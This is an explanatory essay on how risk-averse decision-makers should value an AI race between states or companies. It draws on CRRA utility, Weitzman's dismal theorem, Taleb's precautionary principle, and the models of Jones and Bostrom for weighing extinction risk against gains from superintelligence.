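# The worst outcomes of an AI race and how risk aversion weighs them

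## The race as a gamble and how risk aversion values it

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be first to build AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. The prize is usually superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant work. A competitor may win, lose to a rival, or help cause a disaster that harms everyone. Whether racing is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how bad the worst outcomes are and partly on risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff.

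The question became a practical one in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools that such a slowdown would need. Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

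### Three ways a race can end

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of the gamble, in which two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins and keeps its AI under control scores 1. If the rival wins and keeps its AI under control, the other state suffers a safe loss. It survives, probably as a subordinate, and scores 1 − W, where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing of value. If control over the AI fails, the result is a shared catastrophe that ruins both states. Its cost, C, can exceed the value of winning. The paper puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner has raced and at zero if the winner has paused.

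Companies may see the last outcome differently from states. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but the firms ignore the harm to everyone else, so the worst result for either firm is zero profit. A state that cares whether its citizens live would also count their deaths as a loss.

The alternative to gambling on the race is a settlement in which the parties stop racing and each is promised a share of what AI produces. Existing proposals would achieve part of this. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

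Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, compare sharing the gains from superintelligence to insurance. Nobody knows who will build the first superintelligence, and most people and organisations value extra wealth less the more they already have, so most would benefit from a scheme that redistributed some of the gains. They think the same holds for power. Most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a gamble with the same average: a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none.

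### Putting numbers on risk aversion

Economists usually compare such choices by expected utility. They give each outcome a number, its utility, for how much the decision-maker values it, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. For the race gamble the sum is

chance of winning × u(winning) + chance of safe loss × u(safe loss) + chance of catastrophe × u(catastrophe).

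A settlement that is certain to deliver is worth simply u(promised share), and it beats the race if that is the larger number.

The value of the gamble then depends on the shape of u. If utility rises linearly with resources, the decision-maker is risk-neutral and considers only the average amount of resources the gamble would yield. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes that states are risk-neutral. If each further unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, utility is concave, and losing half of one's resources lowers utility more than gaining the same amount raises it.

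The standard concave functions belong to the family with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. For resources c,

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) when γ is not 1, and u(c) = log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast added resources lose value. At γ = 0 the utility function is a straight line. At γ = 1 it is logarithmic, so every doubling adds the same amount of utility, whether from one unit to two or from a million to two million. The other functions in the family are powers, and *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) shows that they approach the logarithm as γ nears 1 from either side.

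Utility in this family has a lower limit but no upper limit when γ is below 1, and an upper limit but no lower limit when γ is above 1. Log utility, the case γ = 1, has neither. Wakker gives an example for γ = 2, where u(c) = −1/c. A sure $2 is then better than a coin flip between $1 and any prize, however large. The flip's floor, meaning the worst outcome it can lead to, is $1, and no prize is large enough to make up for it. The sure $2 has a utility of −1/2, while the flip's expected utility is half of −1 plus half of the prize's utility, which gets closer to zero as the prize grows but is always negative.

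*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth under existential risk, uses values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and describes this range as comfortably covering the reasonable empirical estimates. But those estimates come from decisions with much smaller stakes, and nobody has measured γ on shares of the world's resources. Wakker notes that experiments with stakes of up to about $200 usually give a γ between 0 and 1, while macroeconomists and finance researchers commonly use about 2, and he warns against applying a figure from one range of outcomes to another.

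### Drexler's case for a secure share

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk given in London, the technologist Eric Drexler (2018) used log utility to argue that AI could remove much of the reason to fight over resources. He returned to the argument in an essay of the same name (Drexler, 2024).

Suppose two parties hold half a unit each. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up with 0.15 units, far less than it started with, so each has good reason to fear the other's greed. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that gets only 10% has 100 units, two hundred times what it started with. On the log scale, moving from half a unit to an equal share of the new total is worth 6.9, and moving to a 90% share is worth 7.5. Taking the larger share adds less than a tenth to the gain from an equal split, and it invites resistance. Drexler concludes that, once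 a party allows for the risk of conflict, trying to take everything has a negative expected payoff, and its best course is to aim for a division the others find reasonably fair.

Log utility supports less of this appealing argument than it first appears to. Moving from a 50% share to a 90% share is worth log 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold. It looks small in the second case only beside the enormous gain that both parties make. Drexler more or less concedes this in a footnote to the essay version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Log utility gives the same value to going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as to going from $100 million to $200 million, although most people would care far more about the first. He replies that people judge outcomes from where they now stand, and that the case depends on their facing the whole expansion as a single decision.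 This is a plausible claim about psychology, but it goes beyond the utility function he starts from.

### A sure half against a bet for everything

A simple example separates the effect of how much a party could gain from the effect of how much it could lose. The party can have half of all resources for certain, or take a bet that gives it everything if it wins and a small share if it loses. How likely must winning be for the bet to be the better choice?

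Under log utility, everything scores log 1 = 0 and the sure half scores log 0.5 = −0.69. If the loser keeps 10%, losing scores −2.30. The two options are level when the chance of losing, multiplied by 2.30, equals 0.69, which makes that chance 30%. The party therefore needs a winning chance above about 70%. The same calculation for other shares and other values of γ gives these thresholds:

| Risk aversion | Loser keeps 10% | Loser keeps 1% | Loser keeps one millionth |
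|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear, γ = 0) | 44% | 49.5% | 50% |
| γ = 0.7 | 62% | 75% | 81% |
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| γ = 1.5 | 81% | 95% | 99.96% |
| γ = 2 | 89% | 99% | 99.9999% |

What the loser keeps hardly affects the chance of winning that a risk-neutral party requires, but it almost entirely determines the chance that a risk-averse party requires. At γ = 2, with the loser keeping 1%, even an infinitely large prize would only lower the required chance from 99% to 98%. In the table's row for γ = 0.7, by contrast, the threshold levels off at about 81% even if the loser keeps nothing. A mildly risk-averse party does not require near-certainty because its utility has a lower limit.

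The example so far leaves out catastrophe. If racing carries the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume, even a party certain to beat its rival has only an 85% chance of a safe win. Under log utility, that party is roughly indifferent between racing and a sure half of the resources if catastrophe is as bad as keeping 1% of them, and should take the sure half if catastrophe is as bad as keeping a millionth. Treating catastrophe as a very small share of resources is a stopgap, since CRRA utility alone does not determine what utility to assign to death. The comparison also assumes that the settlement carries no risk of catastrophe and that the party actually receives its half.

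The split doesn't have to be equal, either. Under log utility, if the loser keeps 1% and we ignore catastrophe, a front-runner with an 80% chance of winning should accept any secure share above about 40%, and a laggard with a 20% chance should accept anything above 2.5%. That leaves a lot of room for a bargain. But if Salib is right about China, states care about rank as well as resources, and a utility function based only on a state's own resources will underestimate the share a laggard would demand.

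### Why growth alone does not favour a settlement

If a richer future multiplies every outcome by the same factor, a risk-averse person with CRRA utility becomes neither more nor less willing to gamble. When every outcome in the example is multiplied by a thousand, log utility adds the same constant to each utility, and the other CRRA functions multiply each utility by the same positive number. Neither change can reverse a ranking, so every threshold in the table stays the same. Wakker points out that no other utility functions have this property.

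Growth matters when one outcome doesn't grow with the others. Suppose the loser keeps exactly what it holds today, half a unit, however large the total becomes. After tenfold growth that is 5% of the total, and under log utility the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above about 77%. After thousandfold growth it is 0.05%, and the required chance rises to 91%. Death is the clearest example of an outcome that doesn't improve with growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant, ū, to the CRRA formula so that being alive can be worth more than being dead. Greater wealth then gives the living more to lose, and Drexler's argument regains much of its force if the fight for everything could kill those who take part. Growth can also favour racing over a settlement that merely freezes development, because the freeze leaves everyone with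 today's holdings and gives up more the more AI could produce.

CRRA may also describe the value of very large fortunes poorly. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a small fraction of great wealth could nearly satisfy many human wants, so whether a super-rich state gives the rest of the world 0.1% of its income or nothing might matter more than whether it gives 10% or 1%. If so, growth shrinks the reward for winning and makes a safe loss to a generous rival easier to bear. The chance of catastrophe and the question of power remain, and Drexler concedes that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic".

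### Four views of the worst outcomes

Much of the disagreement about the race gamble is about how to count its worst outcomes in this calculation. One view, drawing on the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 work on catastrophes, is that any real chance of ruin should rule out the gamble, because no prize can make up for an unlimited loss. Jones treats even extinction as a finite loss, and finds that under log utility a large enough rise in living standards can justify a one-in-three chance of it. Tan argues that a shared catastrophe does not deter racers who fear coming second, because it would harm leader and follower equally and so does not affect the choice between leading and following. Roussel and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a shared catastrophe gives each side a selfish reason to hold back once the harm is large enough relative to the advantage of winning.

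## The view that any real chance of ruin should rule out the gamble

The strictest view of the race gamble is that no prize can justify a real chance of ruin. CRRA utility supports this view mathematically when γ is 1 or more, because it then has no lower limit and the utility of zero resources is minus infinity. Any gamble that might leave zero resources also has an expected utility of minus infinity, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

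Under log utility, no finite prize can offset a chance of zero consumption. A victory that made the winner a trillion times richer would add only 27.6 units of utility. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, gives the general rule that any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected welfare diverge if relative risk aversion is 1 or more. The rule does not hold if relative risk aversion is below 1, or if the decision-maker gives death a finite utility, as Jones does, instead of treating it as zero consumption.

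The penalty is infinite only at zero itself, and how fast it grows as resources approach zero depends heavily on γ. If the bet in the earlier choice between a sure half of all resources and a bet for everything carries a 1% chance of ruin, a party with γ = 2 does better with the sure half if ruin would leave it with less than about 1% of the resources. Under log utility, the sure half is better only if ruin would leave less than about one part in 10^30, which is practically nothing.

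### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A defender of racing might reply that nobody can put a probability on having exactly nothing. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that uncertainty about how bad things could get can produce the infinity anyway. He called this result the dismal theorem.

He sets consumption today at 1 and lets Y stand for the logarithm of consumption in about two centuries, after climate damage. With CRRA utility, an extra unit of consumption then is worth e^(−γY), which rises exponentially as Y falls. The argument has four steps.

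1. Suppose Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and everyone knows its spread. Very low values of Y then become improbable faster than they become painful. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.
2. In practice nobody knows the spread. People have to infer it from a limited number of observations, starting from a prior belief that allows for large values.
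3. Averaging over all the spreads that remain possible turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost alike in the middle, but the Student-t has fat tails, which means that the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size.
4. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially while the probability falls only as a power, so their product grows without limit. The expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

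More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes the problem, because extremes rarely appear in the data. The result holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive level as consumption nears zero. In a companion paper, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman treats the infinite value as equivalent to being willing to give up all output to avoid the disaster.

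Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so other potential catastrophes, though he judged none of them nearly as critical as climate change. His test was how much people already know about the extremes. Astronomers know something about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so they can closely estimate the chance of a large impact. The rapid release of greenhouse gases has no precedent. By that test, the first superintelligence belongs with climate change, because there is no record of earlier ones to learn from.

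However, the theorem is hardly necessary for the race gamble. If racing carries the 15% chance of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model, and catastrophe means zero resources, the infinity follows directly when γ is 1 or more. The theorem matters more to someone who expects a catastrophe to leave survivors with some resources but cannot say how few.

### Ruin as a barrier with no way back

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reach a similar conclusion without relying on a particular utility function. They distinguish harm, which a system can recover from, from ruin, which is permanent. A gambler who loses his whole fortune can't keep betting, and an extinct species can't adapt. When an action could cause global ruin, they want its proponents to show with near-certainty that it is safe, whatever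 its expected benefits.

Part of their case is that repeated risks add up. A one-in-ten-thousand risk looks reasonable once, but a society that accepts it ten thousand times has a 63% chance of ruin. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Like the Kelly criterion, this reasoning is designed for repeated risks.

Their other argument would apply even to a single race. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so a permanent loss is infinite, and any chance of it outweighs gains that are "necessarily finite". But if permanence makes a loss infinite, a permanent benefit, such as the eradication of a disease, should be infinite too. They need a further reason to count duration only for losses.

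Taleb and colleagues do not apply their principle to every danger. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because its accidents are local and well studied. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread through the world's ecosystems. Weitzman came to nearly the opposite view of these crops. He reasoned that nature has already tried countless mutations over millions of years, so a crop bred for human purposes is unlikely to overrun wild plants. Taleb and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that moving a gene from a fish to a tomato bypasses the slow selection that made natural variation safe. Both sides take ruin very seriously but disagree about where the risk of it lies, so a ban on risking ruin still requires judging probabilities.

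### Putting safety first

A safety-first rule is a more practical version of the same idea. The decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest probability of disaster and considers other merits only to break ties. Because the rule compares probabilities, it doesn't require calculating with an infinite loss.

It does require a decision about what counts as disaster. Shared catastrophe clearly does, but a safe loss is harder to classify, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose a front-runner faces these odds, invented for illustration:

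| Option | Shared catastrophe | Safe loss | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Restraint | 2% | 20% | 78% |

If only shared catastrophe counts as disaster, the front-runner should hold back, because restraint lowers the chance of disaster from 5% to 2%. If permanent subordination also counts, it should race, because restraint raises the chance from 10% to 22%. A government that describes defeat by its rival as the end of the nation can therefore use safety-first reasoning to justify racing.

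The rule is also extreme because it would give up any benefit, however large, to lower the chance of disaster by one in a billion. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (Chichilnisky, 2000) proposes a less rigid alternative. Its axioms require a decision-maker to respond to both rare and common events, and they lead to a rule that combines expected utility with a separate concern for catastrophe. This rule can trade a little safety for a large enough gain, but someone still has to choose how much weight to give the catastrophe.

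### When restraint can also end in ruin

An infinite penalty for ruin seems to favour restraint only if restraint carries no risk of ruin. But a secret project might continue after an agreement, or a pandemic might strike that better AI could have stopped. If either could leave a party with nothing, restraint also has an expected utility of minus infinity. The calculation then gives no reason to prefer restraint or racing, even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other to end in ruin.

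Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, point out that gambles with infinite expected utility are inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility theory. One of those axioms requires that, if a person prefers one option to another, adding a small enough chance of something terrible to the better option should not reverse the preference. An infinite loss violates this axiom because any chance of it, however small, would reverse the preference.

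One way to recover a ranking of the two options is to give ruin a finite penalty and increase it without limit. The difference in their chances of ruin eventually outweighs everything else, so the option with the lower chance ranks higher. An infinite penalty, understood as the limit of these finite ones, therefore amounts to a safety-first rule. It supports restraint if racing makes ruin more likely overall, and racing if it makes ruin less likely.

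Weitzman asked whether his principle, taken too literally, would "freeze all progress", and how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as geoengineering. He admitted that he did not know the full answers. Taleb and colleagues are more dismissive. They say that defending genetically modified crops by pointing to the risk of famine is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. That reply is fair when the danger of inaction is local and has other remedies, as they believe famine does, but it doesn't help when both options could end in global ruin.

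Taleb and colleagues have a better answer for a state that wants to race to stop a reckless rival. They warn that new actions to ward off a threat often create further systemic risks, and they prefer to remove whatever is producing the threat. In an AI race, that would mean stopping the dangerous projects, including one's own. This is good advice if both parties follow it, but one party acting alone can remove only its own contribution to the threat.

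### What economists said against Weitzman

William Nordhaus, an economist who pioneered the cost-benefit analysis of climate change, made the most prominent reply. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he argued that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of a deadly asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under CRRA utility with γ above 1, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

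Nordhaus also observed that the theorem does not compare policies, a point other critics developed. Millner reports that Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, noted that an infinite value for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption does not imply an infinite value for the whole amount. Once people have set aside some consumption that is certain to arrive, future consumption can no longer fall to zero, and the value of adding more becomes finite. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can guarantee such a transfer. The same doubt applies to a settlement. A share that was certain to arrive would keep the worst outcome under restraint above zero, so that even an infinite penalty could distinguish restraint from racing, but a promised share that might never arrive would not.

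Other replies challenged the assumption of fat tails. Nordhaus examined economic declines in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of country-years, but the frequency of declines dropped quickly enough with their size that the theorem would apply only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about wars and collapses in commodity prices, but much weaker evidence about losing control of AI, because every country in the sample had survivors and an outside world to trade with.

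Millner adds that the fat tail depends on a particular way of representing ignorance, and that another standard method would produce a thin one. But he finds that slightly different assumptions can bring the dismal result back, for instance if some finite temperature would reduce consumption to zero. The criticism he considers robust is that the CRRA utility function may be the wrong tool for valuing outcomes near zero.

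### The older case for bounded utility

That criticism has a long history. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer discussed the coin-tossing game behind what is now called the St. Petersburg paradox. The game's expected payout is infinite, yet no reasonable person would pay 20 ducats to play. Concave utility resolves the paradox in the original game, but Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function, a new game can bring it back. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are one of the standard foundations of expected utility, at first treated bounded utility as a reasonable but awkward assumption, and only later realised that the axioms implied it.

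Kenneth Arrow found a weaker requirement in 1974. If a concave, increasing utility function has a lower limit, expected utility exists for every gamble with a finite average payoff. Within the CRRA family, only functions with γ below 1 qualify. Unbounded utility can also be consistent. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) extends the classical theories to cover it. Gambles with infinite expected utility remain a problem for this extension, and Arrow and Priebsch conclude that a theorist must either exclude those gambles or bound utility.

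Some economists worry that low risk aversion, which also removes the infinite loss, makes catastrophe count for too little. Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, find that at plausible levels of risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate the evaluation even when its probability is negligible. At low levels, its influence disappears as its probability approaches zero. They consider both results ethically unacceptable. The second seems much easier to accept, since a catastrophe whose probability really is close to zero arguably should have little influence.

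A government's calculation may produce an infinity even if each citizen's utility is bounded. Millner shows that, under some methods of combining preferences, social welfare can be unbounded because a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority dominates the total. The mathematics doesn't settle whether a state should defer to such a minority, which is an ethical question.

### A very large but finite penalty

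Weitzman himself capped the loss by setting a minimum level of consumption, D, below which a person dies, and giving death a utility of zero. He based D on the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut. If that value is 100 times annual consumption and γ is 2, D is about 1% of current consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth 1,000 times consumption per head, D is about 0.1%.

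The resulting penalty is finite but severe. With the higher value, Weitzman calculated that society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, compared with about 33% with the lower value. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and that uncertainty was his main answer to Nordhaus. Weitzman agreed that people would not pay an infinite amount, but argued that removing the infinity leaves a very large number that depends on how the analyst cuts off the tail. Two years later, Weitzman (2011) remained more committed to that basic idea than to the mathematics he had used to express it.

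His capped utility function can rank the options in a race. At γ = 2, even unlimited wealth is worth only slightly more than today's consumption, so it can justify very little added risk of death. A person choosing between today's consumption and a race for unlimited wealth should accept an extra risk of at most about 1% with the lower value and 0.1% with the higher one. If the alternative is a settlement that reliably makes everyone ten times richer, the limits fall to about 0.1% and 0.01%. These limits are all far below the 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model, but they depend heavily on setting γ at 2. Jones finds a much higher tolerance for risk under log utility, so the answer can vary widely once extinction is treated as a finite loss.

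## The view that even extinction has a finite price

If extinction is a finite loss, a large enough benefit can justify some risk of it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (circulated in 2023, published in 2024), Jones calculates how much. He imagines a planner who decides for humanity how long to use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

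### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first of Jones's two models, each year of using the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ (delta) of ending humanity. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones supposes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. Being dead has a utility of zero, so the planner chooses T to maximise

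e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The best stopping point comes from comparing the gain and the loss from one more year. The extra year raises consumption by g × c. Each added unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the marginal utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The loss is δ × u(c), because extinction takes away the whole utility of being alive. The planner should continue while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

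v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life. A value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left implies $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones then chooses the constant ū so that v equals six today. If today's consumption is 1, ū is 6 under log utility, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3.

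Suppose the AI produces growth of 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and the planner should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
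| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Under log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c and reaches ten only after consumption grows 55-fold. At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1 and reaches ten after consumption rises by 57%. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and this relative value rises faster when γ is higher.

With 10% growth and an annual risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life today is worth 6, so the planner should never use the AI. Jones uses that same value of life today in every case, so γ affects when to stop but not whether to start. At this growth rate, the planner should start only if the annual risk is below about 1.7%.

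Jones describes the two annual risks as "completely made up", and the results under log utility change drastically with them. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the planner should use the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction in total. The safer AI leads to a greater overall risk because the planner uses it for so much longer. In the one-in-three case, consumption rises 55-fold if people survive, but the planner risks everyone's life to raise expected utility by only about 12%. Survival raises utility from 6 to 10, and a 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7.

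### Why log utility no longer forbids the gamble

These results are consistent with the argument that, under log utility, no prize can justify any chance of zero consumption, because Jones does not treat death as zero consumption. He gives it a utility of zero, six units below life today. In his log formula, being alive also has a utility of zero when consumption is 0.25% of today's level, or about $100 a year, so extinction is as bad as everyone living on that amount. Any chance that people would survive with zero consumption would still be infinitely bad.

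Setting the utility of death at zero, whether or not that is the right value, changes why risk aversion leads to caution. In Weitzman's argument, a high γ makes the worst outcomes worse. Jones's model fixes the loss from extinction at six units of utility for every γ, so a high γ leads to caution by making the best outcomes less valuable. At γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth is worth only one unit more than life today. A planner offered infinite wealth immediately, in a single bet, should accept at most a one-in-seven (about 14%) risk of extinction.

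That limit is much higher than the 1% that follows from Weitzman's capped utility function at the same γ. The limits differ because Weitzman's figure of 100 for the value of life compares a whole life with one year's consumption, while Jones's figure of six compares one year of life with one year's consumption. Replacing six with 100 in Jones's formula gives a limit of 1%. AI would change consumption for the rest of people's lives, so Jones's comparison seems better here because it measures the gain and the loss over the same period.

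### What longer lives add

Jones's second model is closer to the decision whether to launch a superintelligence. The planner either adopts the AI, which carries a single risk of extinction at the start, or does without it forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. Jones also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk that the planner should accept.

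| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. The limit is 7.1%, half the one-in-seven figure above, because ordinary growth would eventually provide half of the discounted benefit anyway. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. The infinite benefit outweighs everything else, just as an infinite penalty for ruin would.

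Longer lives have such a large effect because an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction, while extra consumption quickly loses value at γ = 2 or 3. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. A person can then expect 50 discounted years of life with a 1% death rate, and 67 with a 0.5% death rate. By this rough calculation, the longer life exactly makes up for a 25% risk of extinction, even if consumption doesn't rise.

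The 15% risk of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model of the race falls between these results. At γ = 2, the planner should refuse that risk if AI only makes people richer, but accept it if AI also halves the death rate. So for a fairly risk-averse planner, the case for gambling on superintelligence depends much more on lower mortality than on greater wealth.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting. If AI does not lower the death rate, a planner who hardly discounts the future should accept almost no risk, because extinction would destroy a practically endless future. If AI halves the death rate, Jones finds that the same planner should accept a risk of about 91%, even at γ = 3. The figure is this high partly because he keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. But with a constant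 number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Both results assume that medicine would never make the same progress without AI. If ordinary research doubled lifespans within a few centuries in the example with constant births, AI would help only the generations born before then. But extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so hardly any risk of it would be worth taking.

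### Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his argument mainly on the longer lives that superintelligence could bring. He compares developing it to having dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

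In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk is 33%.

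Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk. In a reply to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that calling it "acceptable" would risk being "highly misleading", because the model leaves out the distribution of gains and the diminishing value of extra years. The reader's mistake is understandable, since Bostrom headed the table of these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". He also says that his analysis does not, by itself, support any particular policy.

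The 97% figure falls under ordinary changes to the assumptions. If people discount future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas give a break-even risk of 44% for a choice between launching now and never launching. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%. Adding concave utility lowers it to 61%.

For that last step, Bostrom uses CRRA utility with γ = 0.26, a typical value from research on how people value the length of their lives. This value can't be compared with Jones's values of 2 and 3, because it applies to years of life instead of consumption. The finite penalty for extinction depends on γ being below 1. Immediate death leaves a person with zero further years, so at γ = 1 or above the penalty would again be infinite, and no chance of immediate death would be worth taking. People do accept small risks of death for modest benefits, so a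 value below 1 is more realistic.

### How long to wait for safer AI

A choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later, when safety research has made the AI less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by a constant percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

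(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the decision-maker should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. At that point, another year of waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the people who would die in the meantime.

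The table shows the best delay at this rate of progress as Bostrom adds further assumptions.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% annual discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
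| The same, with concave utility (γ = 0.26) | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the second row, discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that superintelligence might add. A better life after launch makes people more eager to launch, and concave utility makes them more careful again. Under the last set of assumptions, a decision-maker who starts with a risk of 20% or more eventually launches when the risk is around 20%. If safety work halves the risk every year, the launch risk falls to about 4%. The launch risk therefore depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, and Bostrom explores a wide range of rates without estimating which is right.

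Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of waiting. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population in a year. The 2.5% rate gives the right average life expectancy only by assuming that the young are as likely to die soon as the old. Under the same formula, with the actual death rate and no discounting, the decision-maker would wait until the risk fell to about 6%. Starting from 20%, that would take roughly a decade instead of eight months.

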